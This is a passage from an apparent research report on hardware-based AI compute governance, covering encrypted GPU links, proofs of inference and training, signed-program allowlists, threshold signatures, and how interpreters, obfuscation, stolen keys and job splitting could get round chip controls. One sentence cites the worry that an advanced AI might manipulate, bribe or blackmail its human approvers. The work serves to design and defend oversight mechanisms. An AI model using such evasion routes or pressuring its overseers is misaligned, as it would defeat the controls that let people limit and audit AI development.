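Even with perfect load-time checks, a device would have to keep watching to make sure that approved chips exchange data only with each other. Petrie and Aarne estimated what it would cost an H100 to encrypt its links:

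share of computing power = bytes per second × operations per byte ÷ operations per second

The standard cipher AES-256 puts data through 14 rounds of about four operations each, which Petrie and Aarne approximate as 50 operations per byte. Authentication, which reveals whether anyone has altered a message, adds about 25 more, for a total of 75. An H100 performs 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit integer operations per second.

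| Link | Bytes per second | Operations per second for encryption | Share of the H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, to neighbouring GPUs | 900 × 10⁹ | 6.75 × 10¹³ | 3.4% |
| The GPU's own memory | 3,000 × 10⁹ | 2.25 × 10¹⁴ | 11.4% |
| PCIe, to the wider network | 128 × 10⁹ | 9.6 × 10¹² | 0.5% |

Petrie and Aarne's line for PCIe mistakenly lists 3,000 gigabytes a second, which would give 11%. Their answer of about 0.5% matches the 128 gigabytes a second they give for PCIe elsewhere.

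The calculation assumes that every link is always full and that the accelerator's own arithmetic units do the encryption. Dedicated circuits would do this work instead and could prepare part of the cipher before the data arrived, so encryption itself would add almost no delay. Encrypting both NVLink and PCIe comes to 3.9%, within the 5% that Petrie and Aarne guess companies might accept for the sake of regulation. Encrypting memory as well would far exceed that.

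Measurements now exist for a related system. In NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, the GPU encrypts its links to the host computer and to other GPUs, and it can attest to its state. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a vendor of the technology, ran the same jobs on the same eight B200 GPUs with this mode on and off:

| Job | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with well-configured software | Under 1% |
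| Inference on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Inference with standard software settings | 30–40% |

In confidential mode, the GPU does arithmetic at its normal speed, and the slowdown comes from communication. Each kernel launch takes about 12 microseconds longer because the command crosses an encrypted channel. In a test program that launched 181 kernels for each step of output, confidential mode lengthened a step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. Recording the whole step as a single graph, which the GPU replays on one command, cut the slowdown to 4%. A proof-gated chip could probably save time similarly by approving a recorded graph, together with its arguments, instead of 181 separate launches.

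Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange data over encrypted links. The slowdown of 10–13% is at least three times Petrie and Aarne's estimate for NVLink, but that estimate covers the arithmetic of encryption and leaves out the time that GPUs spend waiting for slower links. The experiment used only one server, so the slowdown for a training run that spans thousands of servers is still unknown. Asad and Grunseid assumed that the mode is secure and measured only its effect on speed.

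### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A load-time proof covers everything a program might do, while a cryptographic proof of inference covers only one run. The provider first publishes a commitment, similar to a hash, that fixes the model's weights W. For each reply y to a prompt x, the provider then proves that y = F(W, x, r), where F is the model's calculation and r is a random seed used to choose between possible words. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it doesn't reveal the weights.

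Checking can take much less computation than repeating the calculation. Suppose somebody claims that C is the product of A and B, all 8,192 by 8,192 matrices. Multiplying A and B again takes about 1.1 × 10¹² operations. Instead, the checker can pick a random list of numbers, v, and compare A × (B × v) with C × v, which takes about 4 × 10⁸ operations, or roughly 2,700 times fewer. If the calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime, the chance that a wrong C passes is at most one divided by that prime. Modern systems extend this idea so that the checker doesn't need the matrices.

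This convenience means more work for the prover, which has to commit to the calculation's intermediate values and show that each one follows from the others. For 4,096 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights, Solberg's program commits to 117 billion numbers. It works with remainders after division by a prime of about 2.1 billion. Because 5 and 5 plus the prime leave the same remainder, it also has to prove that no number is large enough to be confused with another in this way.

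Proving has become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a system from 2024, on a model with 7 billion weights and found that a proof took 388 seconds. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. This is a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights, of which each token uses about 16 billion. An earlier proof for the same model had taken 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100. Solberg compares the three systems:

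| System | Weights used per token | Text covered | Time to prove | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve | 16 billion | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 223 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| Sable | 32 billion | 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds | No |

The systems ran on different GPUs and prove different things, so the times are only roughly comparable. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the most likely next token, while a Sable proof covers every token in the reply. Sable would reveal a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so for now it suits models whose weights are already public.

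Proving an answer still takes far more computation than producing it. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times the computation of normal inference for the 32-billion-weight model, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives 72 to 94 times for FlashProve. At 50 times, a provider who proved every answer would use about 98% of its computing power on proofs. In both systems, checking one proof takes 17 to 19 seconds on ordinary processors.

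A provider could prove a random sample of its answers instead. Proving one answer in 1,000 at 72 times the normal cost adds about 7% to the total. If a provider secretly used another model for 1% of a million answers, the chance that none of them would be among the 1,000 sampled is about 1 in 23,000. The provider must commit to its answers before anyone chooses the sample, or it could cheat on the others.

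*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) samples within each answer. If a fraction σ of the calculation is wrong, k random samples all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. The default settings use 315 samples and tolerate errors in just under half of the calculation. Tightening the limit to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much work per proof. Song's method also works with the arithmetic providers already use. FlashProve and Sable prove statements about a whole-number version of the model, so a provider has to serve that version for the proof to describe its real service. Sable's version picks the same next token as the original model 86% of the time.

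*Towards Verifiable AI* describes a method that needs far less work, committing to a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and checking it in 12.4 milliseconds. However, the method relies on observed statistical differences between models, which provide weaker security than cryptography.

These proofs can't stop a job from starting, because they don't exist until the work is done. Constantin reports that regulators could use FlashProve to check that a provider's chips were serving approved models. The proofs would support this only for the answers they covered. Song points out that such a proof shows only that the provider has a valid record of the calculation, not which GPU did the work. To rule out other jobs, a regulator would also have to know that the proven answers accounted for all the chips' working time.

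Trusting the software also remains a problem. Anthropic's team proved in Lean that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but according to Pogorelec, the proof doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A proof of training can show that a known training program, applied to recorded data, produced the finished weights, or only that the finished weights have some property. Proving the training itself takes far more computation, because every step includes running the model, working out how to adjust the weights and adjusting them. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an old image classifier. At that rate, a million steps would take about 28 years to prove.

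Liang and colleagues prove a property of the finished model instead. The trainer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test texts, because a trainer who knew the texts could otherwise train the model on them. The trainer then proves the model's score on those texts. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, though these times cover only the main operations. The auditor's check took less than half a second.

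A proof like this could support a rule that a model must pass an evaluation before release. It does not show how much computing power the trainer used or where the training data came from.

### Refusals, debugging and delay

A false refusal does less harm at load time than during a run. At load time, a developer whose kernel is safe loses the time it takes to repair the proof. If a check wrongly stops a job already running on 16,000 GPUs, an hour's pause costs $40,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour, the rate in Solberg's cost estimates. In research, a checker that wrongly refused just 1% of the laboratory's 10,000 new kernels each day would leave developers or their AI systems with 100 refusals to deal with.

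Developers may also have to reveal secrets to contest a refusal. For devices that classify jobs by their power use and traffic, Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could reproduce the false alarm with a different, permitted job and share that job instead.

Every kind of check makes debugging harder. When the eBPF verifier rejects a program, its error message gives the instruction where the analysis stopped, but the mistake may be much earlier. The developer has to work out by hand what information the verifier lacked and where the program lost it. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode switches off detailed profiling and precise timing of kernels because they could leak protected data, and some timers can return negative values. One of Asad and Grunseid's early measurements showed a 16% slowdown on a job whose true slowdown was 2%, because an earlier test had left the GPU in a bad state.

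At Chatterjee and colleagues' $3.58 per program, proving memory safety for 10,000 new kernels a day would cost $35,800 a day. Delay may matter most to researchers, who often want to try an idea within minutes of having it, and a hard proof might hold up an experiment for hours.

A regulator could exempt a small group of chips for development. A hundred H100s, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would do 2.6 × 10²³ operations in a month, about a fortieth of the training computation at which the European Union places extra duties on a model's developer. If those chips could not connect to any others, the exemption would weaken a limit on the size of training runs only a little. It would weaken a rule against altering an approved model's weights much more, because retraining a finished model can take far less computation than training it from scratch.

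## Approved-program lists compared with machine-checked proofs

An authority could approve programs individually to avoid the work of proving that every new kernel meets the safety rules. A chip that enforces an allowlist runs only programs the authority has approved, usually by signing them.

### How a chip enforces a list

Take the kernel that multiplies a list of inputs by the weights of the approved model, M. Approving and running it would take five steps:

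1. The authority examines the kernel's machine code, calculates its hash and signs the hash with a private key.
2. The operator loads the kernel and the signature onto the chip. They can arrive by any route, because if anybody alters either of them, the next step fails.
3. The chip calculates the hash of the kernel it received. Using the authority's public key, which the manufacturer has stored in the chip, it confirms that the signature matches that hash.
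4. The chip checks whether the authority has withdrawn its approval.
5. The chip runs the kernel if it passes both checks, and otherwise refuses.

The fourth step, withdrawing approval, is the hardest to enforce. The authority can publish a signed, numbered list of withdrawn hashes, and the chip can reject any list older than the one it has. But an operator can keep using a withdrawn kernel by never loading the new list, unless the chip's permission to work also expires. An approval, like a proof, must also cover the arguments of each launch.

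Chips already do much of this for their own firmware. For example, the H100 checks its firmware's signature at start-up, a process known as secure boot. Petrie and Aarne describe a companion feature, rollback protection, which is a simple form of the fourth step. The chip keeps a version number in secure memory and rejects older firmware, so nobody can reinstall a version with a known flaw. But these checks cover only the firmware, and once an H100 has started, it runs whatever kernels the driver sends.

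*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a list that would also cover kernels. An international authority would certify tasks as specific as running Meta's Llama 70B model on one type of NVIDIA server, and would issue the GPU code for each task. Chips would run only that code. The report estimates that this would take two to five years to develop. It estimates two to 15 years for a list of forbidden operations, such as the step in training that passes errors back through the network, and warns that such a list may be impossible because the mathematics is so similar to that of permitted operations. A forbidden program could also be disguised to get past a list of forbidden operations, but a list of approved programs would still block it.

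### The same kernels under both rules

Suppose one chip requires the authority's signature on each kernel. Another requires a proof that no launch writes to W, the memory that holds M's weights. The two chips would treat some kernels differently:

| Kernel | Chip that requires a signature | Chip that requires a proof |
|---|---|---|
| The correct matrix kernel, with a signature and a proof | Runs it | Runs it |
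| The faulty version that writes one row too many, signed by a reviewer who tested only its output | Runs it | Refuses it |
| The correct kernel after a compiler has reordered its instructions | Refuses it until the authority signs the new version | Runs it once it has a new proof |
| The correct kernel, signed, but with a gap in its proof | Runs it | Refuses it |
| A kernel that copies the weights and trains the copy | Refuses it, because the authority won't sign it | Runs it |

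The reviewer signs the faulty kernel because they missed a detail that the proof had to cover. The kernel that trains a copy passes the proof check because it never writes to W, but a reviewer who read it would probably recognise a training step and refuse to sign.

An authority that signs approved programs can refuse one for any reason or none, without explaining its decision, and it can delay indefinitely. A proof checker rejects a program only if the proof doesn't establish the specification, and developers can run the same checker themselves beforehand. However, somebody still decides what the specification requires. Aarne and Petrie warn that states with enough votes could write rules that slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by one rival. If the specification were public, the rival could at least see the rule and object to it.

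Approved-program lists are slow to admit new programs. If a laboratory compiles 10,000 new kernels a day, reviewing each for ten minutes would take 1,667 hours, the work of more than 200 reviewers on eight-hour days. The authority could automate the review, but its signature would then mean only that its software had found nothing wrong. If that software were a proof checker, the chips would need to check only signatures, but operators would still have to send their kernels to the authority. Review is much less of a burden for a company that serves a few models with the same kernels for months.

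Some developers may be unwilling to send their kernels to an authority. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a verifier may need substantial access to a developer's algorithms before it can approve workloads, and compares the sensitivity of such code in some futures to that of nuclear weapon locations. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an inspector could read records of past workloads in a controlled room and leave with only what they remember. An AI agent might later do this job and report only its conclusion. The same arrangement could work for kernels.

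With machine-checked proofs, the chip can check a kernel itself, so nobody outside the operator's data centre has to see the code. A zero-knowledge proof could let a rival state confirm the result from outside without seeing the code either. Omohundro's *Regulating AGI* reports that developers have already made zero-knowledge versions of general theorem provers such as Lean.

### Stolen keys and faulty specifications

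A thief who copied the authority's private key could sign a kernel that overwrites W, and every chip that trusted the key would run it. The thief's signatures would be indistinguishable from genuine ones, so the authority would have to replace the key and sign every approved program again. Some chips could not accept a replacement. Ansari describes a proposed off-switch that stores its public keys in memory that nobody can change after manufacture. This prevents an owner from substituting another key, but the chip would also keep trusting a key after its private half was stolen. The usual remedy is to keep the private half of the permanent key offline and use it only to approve working keys, which the authority can replace.

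Attackers can exploit a faulty specification without stealing anything. If the regulator left out the rule that fixes which kernels may run, any operator could train a copy of M's weights, with a valid proof, on any chip that used the specification. With an approved-program list, one mistaken signature admits only one program. But outsiders can look for loopholes in a public specification before anyone exploits them, and one correction closes a loophole on every chip that receives it.

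A specification can also be precise and free of loopholes but still of little use. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying compliance with a technical rule, such as a limit on training operations, doesn't show that the rule addresses the danger it was written to prevent. Reviewers who sign programs must also judge whether their criteria address the danger, but they can reconsider this for each program.

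Proof-gating still requires an authority, because a chip needs a way to check that its specification is genuine. That authority must sign the specification, the proof checker, the description of the chip's instructions and every update to them. Anyone who stole the signing key could sign a specification with no requirements, and any program would then pass with a trivial proof.

Omohundro wants people to write the rules and proof checkers to make the individual decisions. He suggests that organisations like NIST, the US standards agency, could produce specifications for security and correctness. He objects to having people approve each action of an advanced AI system because they would be too slow and take in too little information, and the AI might manipulate, bribe or blackmail them. For a chip, his approach would replace thousands of approvals a day with occasional decisions about the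 rules. The people who signed those rules could take more care over each decision, but a mistake or a bribe would affect far more programs.

### Three signatures out of five

Splitting the authority among several signers makes a stolen key less dangerous. The flexHEG reports propose that a guarantee processor should accept an update only if at least k of n authorised parties have signed it. Suppose there are five signers, A to E, and an update needs three signatures. The procedure that Petrie and Aarne describe would handle a batch of six signatures like this:

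| Signature | What the processor does | Valid signers so far |
|---|---|---|
| From A | Accepts it | 1 |
| From A again | Skips it as a duplicate | 1 |
| From F, who is not an authorised signer | Skips it | 1 |
| From D, on an earlier draft of the update | Rejects it, because the hash is different | 1 |
| From B | Accepts it | 2 |
| From C | Accepts it and approves the update | 3 |

Without the check for duplicates, A could approve the update alone by signing it three times.

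A thief would now need three of the five signers' keys. If the thief had a 5% chance of stealing each key, independently of the others, the chance of stealing at least three would be about 1 in 860, compared with 1 in 20 for a single key. But the thefts might not be independent if all five signers used the same flawed equipment. *Governable AI* (2025) proposes a similar scheme for a device that enforces rules on AI systems. Each signer's private key is in the cryptographic chip of a USB device. The signer's computer sends the hash to this chip and gets back a signature, so the computer never needs the key.

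When an update needs k = 3 of n = 5 signatures, blocking it takes three refusals, or n − k + 1. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, but if only two signers refused, the other three could still approve the update. Requiring all five signatures would make theft harder, but then a single refusal or lost key could stop every update, including repairs to security flaws.

An update can also change who the signers are. If three signatures were enough, A, B and C could remove D and E. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for some updates than for others. In the running example, adjusting the operation budget, N, within an agreed range might require three signatures, and replacing the proof checker might require four.

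For agreements between rival states, Aarne and Petrie prefer to require every signer's approval for new rules, because a major state would probably refuse to join if the others could outvote it. But the rules could then be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant signer would accept. The rules would also expire, perhaps every three months, so that chips couldn't keep using old ones. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the current rules, so that no single state could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign new ones.

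This creates an opportunity to cheat. After everybody had agreed to stricter rules, a group large enough to approve an extension could secretly extend the old ones for chips in a hidden data centre, and those chips could not detect that newer rules existed. A signature proves that a state has signed something, but it is much harder to prove that the state hasn't signed something else. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each signer's key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and won't sign conflicting updates, but they leave the details to further research.

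### Approval before a training run starts

Several proposals apply the same idea to individual training runs. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that would process a workload only if every party sharing control had signed it. Within one country, the signers might include regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and think only extreme scenarios might justify it.

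*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches a gradual route to approval by regulators. Companies would first notify the government of their largest planned runs. Later they would submit a risk assessment covering the model's expected capabilities, the company's security and its testing plans, with evidence for each. Eventually they might need approval before starting, as companies do for rocket launches. Belfield expected that only a few companies would be capable of such runs, and that each would do one or two a year. At that rate, five companies would need at most ten decisions a year, which people could review far more carefully than 10,000 kernels a day.

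The signers would have to decide exactly what they were approving. A signature could cover the hashes of the training program and the data, the number of accelerators and the operation budget. The approval should also let the run resume from its own saved weights after an interruption. Meta's training run for Llama 3 stopped more than eight times a day on average, and it would hardly have advanced if every restart had needed new signatures from five governments. The chips would need evidence that the weights came from the approved run, since the developer could otherwise substitute a more capable model.

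The number of signatures required determines who has power over developers. If five governments can sign and all of them must, any one can stop a run. If one signature is enough, a run is blocked only when all five refuse. Petrie and colleagues mention both options for licences that let chips operate. Requiring every signature protects better against dangerous runs but worse against a government that abuses its power. Sastry and colleagues warn that a veto could give each holder enormous power over technical progress. Signers would also need enough information about a run to judge it, and some of that information would be commercially or personally sensitive.

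Nobody has built a prototype. Ansari lists unanswered questions, including how to manage the keys, who chooses the signers, how much delay approval would add and what to do if a signer doesn't respond. Counting silence as refusal would let a signer veto a run without giving a reason, while counting it as consent would let an attacker get a run approved by cutting off a signer's communications.

### Proofs for mechanical rules, signatures for judgements

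Approved-program lists can use signature checks, which chips already rely on and manufacturers know how to build, although no accelerator on sale applies them to every kernel. Lists can also take account of anything people can judge. A signer can refuse to approve a program because a company has poor security, because an evaluation left out an important kind of attack, or because a model has proved dangerous since its release. Nobody knows how to express most of these reasons as a theorem. But a list is only as reliable as its signers, and it fails if an approved program can run unapproved ones.

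Machine-checked proofs apply the same rule to every developer, including companies from rival states, and developers don't have to trust an official or reveal their code. Trying to prove a kernel safe can also expose mistakes that reviewers miss, such as the extra row in the matrix kernel, and a new kernel can run as soon as somebody proves it safe. But proofs cover only properties that people can state precisely, such as memory use and operation counts, and no accelerator yet requires proofs.

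These strengths are largely complementary, so a chip could use both. It might start a workload with M only if three conditions hold:

- The evaluators have signed a statement that the model with a given hash passed a test, E, and that E was an adequate test.
- The weights in the chip's memory have that hash, and the kernels have the hash on record for M.
- A proof shows that no launch writes to W and that the launches together use at most N operations.

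The first condition depends on people's judgement, while the chip can check the other two mechanically. The original rule for M already relied partly on judgement, because an authority had to put M's hash on record. In Petrie and Aarne's suggestion for training data, an auditor likewise judges whether the data came from people, and the device only compares hashes.

Stronger proofs would reduce what the authority has to inspect. If a proof showed that an operator's kernels compute exactly what a reference program for M computes and write nothing except the results, the authority would need to approve only the weights and the reference program. The operator could then keep rewriting the kernels to make them faster without showing them to anybody. Zhang and colleagues' proofs cover the results but not stray writes, so for now the authority would have to sign the kernels as well.

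If the evaluators approve an inadequate test, people could use M to cause harm even though the chip keeps M's weights unchanged and its operations within budget. Petrie and colleagues warn that irrevocable approvals of models are risky, because a model's full potential for misuse may not become clear until long after its release. They also see an advantage in having chips always allow some workloads, because this would limit the power of whoever controls the signatures. An authority could permanently approve proven kernels but keep the right to withdraw its approval of models, because a kernel's proof remains valid however people use the model.

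## Interpreters, emulation and obfuscation as limits on program approval

An authority that approves a kernel approves everything the kernel can do. Most kernels can't do much, but an interpreter, such as the standard version of Python, reads another program as data and carries out its instructions. A chip can check an interpreter's hash and signature, but this doesn't show which programs the interpreter will run.

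### Five rows that train a model

The kernel below is a very small interpreter. Its working memory, D, has n cells. Its program is a table, P, with S rows of four numbers: an operation code, two cells to read and one cell to write.

```
for s = 0, 1, ..., S − 1:
    (op, a, b, c) = P[s]
    if a, b or c is not a cell of D: stop
    if op = 1: D[c] = D[a] + D[b]
    if op = 2: D[c] = D[a] × D[b]
```

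Suppose D starts with an input of 3 in cell 0, a weight of 2 in cell 1, the negative of the correct answer (−10) in cell 2 and the negative of the learning step (−0.1) in cell 3. The last two are stored as negatives so that the kernel only has to add and multiply.

| Row of P | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1, 4 | Multiplies the input by the weight | Prediction: 6 |
| 1, 4, 2, 5 | Subtracts the correct answer | Error: −4 |
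| 2, 5, 0, 6 | Multiplies the error by the input | −12 |
| 2, 6, 3, 6 | Multiplies by −0.1 | 1.2 |
| 1, 1, 6, 1 | Adds the result to the weight | New weight: 3.2 |

If the table has only the first row, the interpreter runs a model with one weight. With all five rows, it trains the model, which then predicts 9.6 instead of 6. The kernel's machine code is the same both times, so the authority's signature is valid for both jobs. If the interpreter also had an operation code for jumping to another row when a cell is negative, it could run any program that fits in its table and memory and finishes within S steps.

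The authority can close this gap by treating the table as code and signing it too. This works if the table is fixed, but if new tables arrive with users' data, somebody has to inspect each one.

It is simpler to keep interpreters off the chip. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that use personal data only to answer a user's request and then keep none of it. According to the Apple text that Gruber (2024) quotes, these servers have no debugging tools and no remote shell, an interpreter for the commands an administrator types. Code signing also prevents such mechanisms from loading additional code. Apple's aim was privacy, but a chip that enforced an allowlist would need similar restrictions. Code signing alone would not be enough, because a signed program can still interpret its data as instructions.

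### Matrix kernels and the order of launches

General matrix kernels have a milder form of the same problem. If each cell in the toy example held a matrix instead of a single number, and each row launched an approved kernel, the five rows would make up most of a real training step. The kernels that multiply and add matrices for inference can also do so for training. They can copy a model's weights too, since multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) returns the same matrix.

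The problem is milder because the program is now the list of launches, which the chip receives and can check. A plain matrix kernel also can't choose its next operation based on its data. But the first clause of the rule for M covers only the hash of the kernels and weights, and it should also cover the order of the launches and their arguments. Otherwise, an operator could use M's own kernels to train a copy of M.

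### When code can hide its purpose

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that recognises every forbidden program, but a reviewer might still understand the particular program under review. Obfuscation makes this harder by rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is difficult to understand. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues studied an ideal form called a virtual black box, in which the rewritten code reveals nothing that couldn't be learned by running it. They proved that no method can achieve this for every program.

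The argument uses two programs that share two secret numbers, α and β. The first returns β when its input is α, and 0 otherwise. The second takes a program as input and returns 1 if that program returns β when given α. Someone who has the code of both can run the second on the first and get 1, however thoroughly the code has been scrambled. Someone who can only send inputs and read outputs will almost certainly never guess α, so the first program will seem to them to always return 0. The code of these programs therefore always reveals something that their outputs do not, and the same is true when the two are merged into one program.

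This result gives a reviewer little reassurance because, as *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024) points out, the programs it concerns are designed to reveal their secrets, and practical programs probably aren't. Ideal hiding is also possible for some narrower classes of programs. In *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, Wichs and Zirdelis achieve it for programs that do a calculation on their input and release a message only if the result matches a secret target. Their method assumes that a well-studied lattice problem is hard.

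A program like this could behave well until someone supplied the right input. If that input were 128 random bits and each test had an equal chance of matching it, a billion tests a second for a century would have about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of finding it. Reading the code wouldn't reveal the input either.

For programs in general, researchers have settled for indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which guarantees that nobody can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs of the same size that compute the same function. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed how to construct iO for all programs of reasonable size, written as circuits. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) cites a result that an efficient iO method hides as much as any efficient method can. However, *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary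 Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) proved that if iO exists, black-box hiding fails for many more kinds of program when an attacker has some additional information. These include pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key.

Requiring a proof guards against hidden triggers much better than a reviewer can, provided the specification covers every input. If a program breaks the rule on the trigger input, its producer would have to prove a false statement, and a sound checker would reject the proof. Obfuscation also makes honest proofs harder to write, so a producer who obfuscates a harmless program risks having the chip refuse it. But obfuscation can still hide a program's purpose if the specification doesn't mention that purpose.

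For now, iO takes far too much computation to hide a training run. In one early line of constructions, obfuscating a formula of size s increased its size to roughly s^10.92. Later work reduced this to s^5, at which a formula of size 1,000 would still grow to about 10^15, ignoring constant factors. Newer methods do much better in theory. *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs* describes known methods in which the size of the obfuscated program doesn't depend on its running time. This would suit a short training program that runs for months, but the chip would still have to execute every step.

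Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, cut one part of the overhead of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) by an estimated factor of at least 2¹¹⁸ but still call iO "far from practical". Saha, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *HardCODE*, report what they believe is the first practical demonstration, though it also relies on a tamper-proof device to hold a secret key. They obfuscated C-17, a standard test circuit with six logic gates and five one-bit inputs. These inputs have only 32 possible combinations, so anyone could hide the circuit's design by publishing a table of its outputs. The roadmap in *Machina iO*, by the Ethereum Foundation's PSE team, aims for inputs of 64 bits or more, which would require a table of at least 1.8 × 10¹⁹ entries.

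### Bounds that hold for every program

Although nobody can tell from the toy interpreter's code what it will compute, it is easy to prove something about everything it could compute:

For every table P and all starting contents of D, the kernel writes only to D and does at most S additions and multiplications on the cells of D.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Only the last two lines write to main memory, and both write to D[c].
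2. The kernel reaches those lines only if c is a cell of D.
3. Each pass through the loop does at most one of the two operations, because op can't be both 1 and 2, and there are at most S passes.

If D doesn't overlap W, the memory that holds M's weights, no table can make this kernel overwrite those weights. The proof doesn't require inspecting the table's rows.

*Femto-Containers* (2022) describes an interpreter that lets several customers run their own programs on a microcontroller, a small processor for devices such as sensors. Researchers used the proof assistant Coq to verify the interpreter and a program that checks each customer's code before its first run, together about 500 lines of C. The check confirms that every jump lands inside the customer's program. The interpreter then compares each memory address with a list of permitted regions as the program runs, because programs calculate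 addresses from data. Limits on instructions and jumps make every program stop. A program limited to 1,000 instructions and 100 jumps, for example, can execute at most 100,000 instructions. The guarantee also covers programs written after the proof was finished.

A limit on output works the same way. The weights of the 70-billion-parameter model take up about 141 gigabytes at two bytes each. If the chips could send out only one gigabyte a day, an operator who secretly trained such a model would need at least 141 days to move it elsewhere, whichever program had trained it. But the operator could still use the model on those chips.

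Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data that it cannot read. In principle, an operator could encrypt an interpreter's table and have the chip run a program that no reviewer could read. The chip would still have to perform the operations, so a limit on their number would still apply. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the running time and the length of the text as public, even though the text itself is secret.

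### Restricted languages and framework-only access

A chip's designers can also make interpreters harder to write. The instruction set in *Femto-Containers* has no jumps to calculated destinations, so a checker can find every jump's destination before the program starts. Petrie and Aarne suggest making a software framework the only way to use an accelerator. The framework could require developers to declare the whole computation in advance, which would rule out loops whose length depends on the data. It could also require them to declare the model's architecture, and it could allocate the hardware itself.

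These restrictions don't remove every interpreter. The toy interpreter has no loop of variable length, since it always runs for at most S steps. It does need to choose cells and operations according to its data, but AI models need to do some of this too. A language model looks up each token in a table, and a mixture-of-experts model chooses which blocks of weights to use. A framework strict enough to exclude every interpreter might also exclude some models that developers want to run. Even if an interpreter is allowed, a fixed S limits the length of the job, so the bound on operations holds.

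Petrie and Aarne think it might be easier to adapt PyTorch than to write a new framework, but they warn that its developers never intended it to be secure. A function that accepted arbitrary code would undo all the other restrictions.

### What emulation costs

If a chip runs only approved machine code, an operator can run an unapproved program only through an approved one, which is usually slow. *Femto-Containers* compared ways to calculate a checksum of 360 bytes on a microcontroller. The last column below applies each slowdown to the training run of 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take 21 days on 8,960 TPUs at full speed.

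| Method | Time for the checksum | Slowdown | Time for the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine code compiled from C | 27 μs | None | 21 days |
| WebAssembly interpreter | 980 μs | 36 times | 2 years |
| rBPF interpreter, based on Linux's eBPF | 2,133 μs | 79 times | 4.5 years |
| JavaScript interpreter | 14,726 μs | 545 times | 31 years |
| Python interpreter | 16,325 μs | 605 times | 34 years |

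In *Differentiate the Evaluator, Not the Program* (2026), a specialised program for estimating a system's state from noisy measurements ran about 55 times faster than an interpreted version on an ordinary processor. None of these timings comes from an accelerator, so the last column is only an illustration. People usually avoid such slowdowns by translating the interpreted program into machine code, but a chip that ran only approved code would not run the translated code.

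Encrypted computation is far slower than unencrypted computation. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 94.5 seconds on one H100 to process 128 encrypted tokens with Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and 25.3 seconds on eight. Fan and colleagues' system took 366.4 seconds on one. Without encryption, the matrix arithmetic requires about 2 × 10¹² operations, which an H100 doing 10¹⁵ a second would finish in two milliseconds. Even at a tenth of that speed, the unencrypted run would be more than 4,000 times faster than *TurboFHE* on one H100.

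A chatbot can also act as an interpreter if a user types a list of instructions and asks it to follow them. The 70-billion-parameter model performs 160 billion operations per token, so it would perform at least that many for each step it wrote out.

However, slowness is a barrier only if the interpreter's instructions are small. AI developers already run their jobs through Python, and this barely slows them down because each line of Python can launch a large matrix multiplication. At the 3.45 microseconds that Asad and Grunseid measured for submitting a kernel, launching ten kernels a second takes 0.003% of the time. An operator who can launch approved matrix kernels in any order therefore has an interpreter with almost no slowdown. If the chip also fixes the order and arguments of the launches, the operator can build only a slow interpreter.

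A 55-fold slowdown is a much better defence against training a leading model than against altering one. Retraining the 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. Even with the slowdown, 100 H100s could finish in a little over seven hours.

### Splitting a job into many

An operator could also split a forbidden job among several programs that each stay within their limits. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as an unsolved problem for classifying workloads from outside, because a customer can add misleading activity or spread the work across several cloud accounts and companies.

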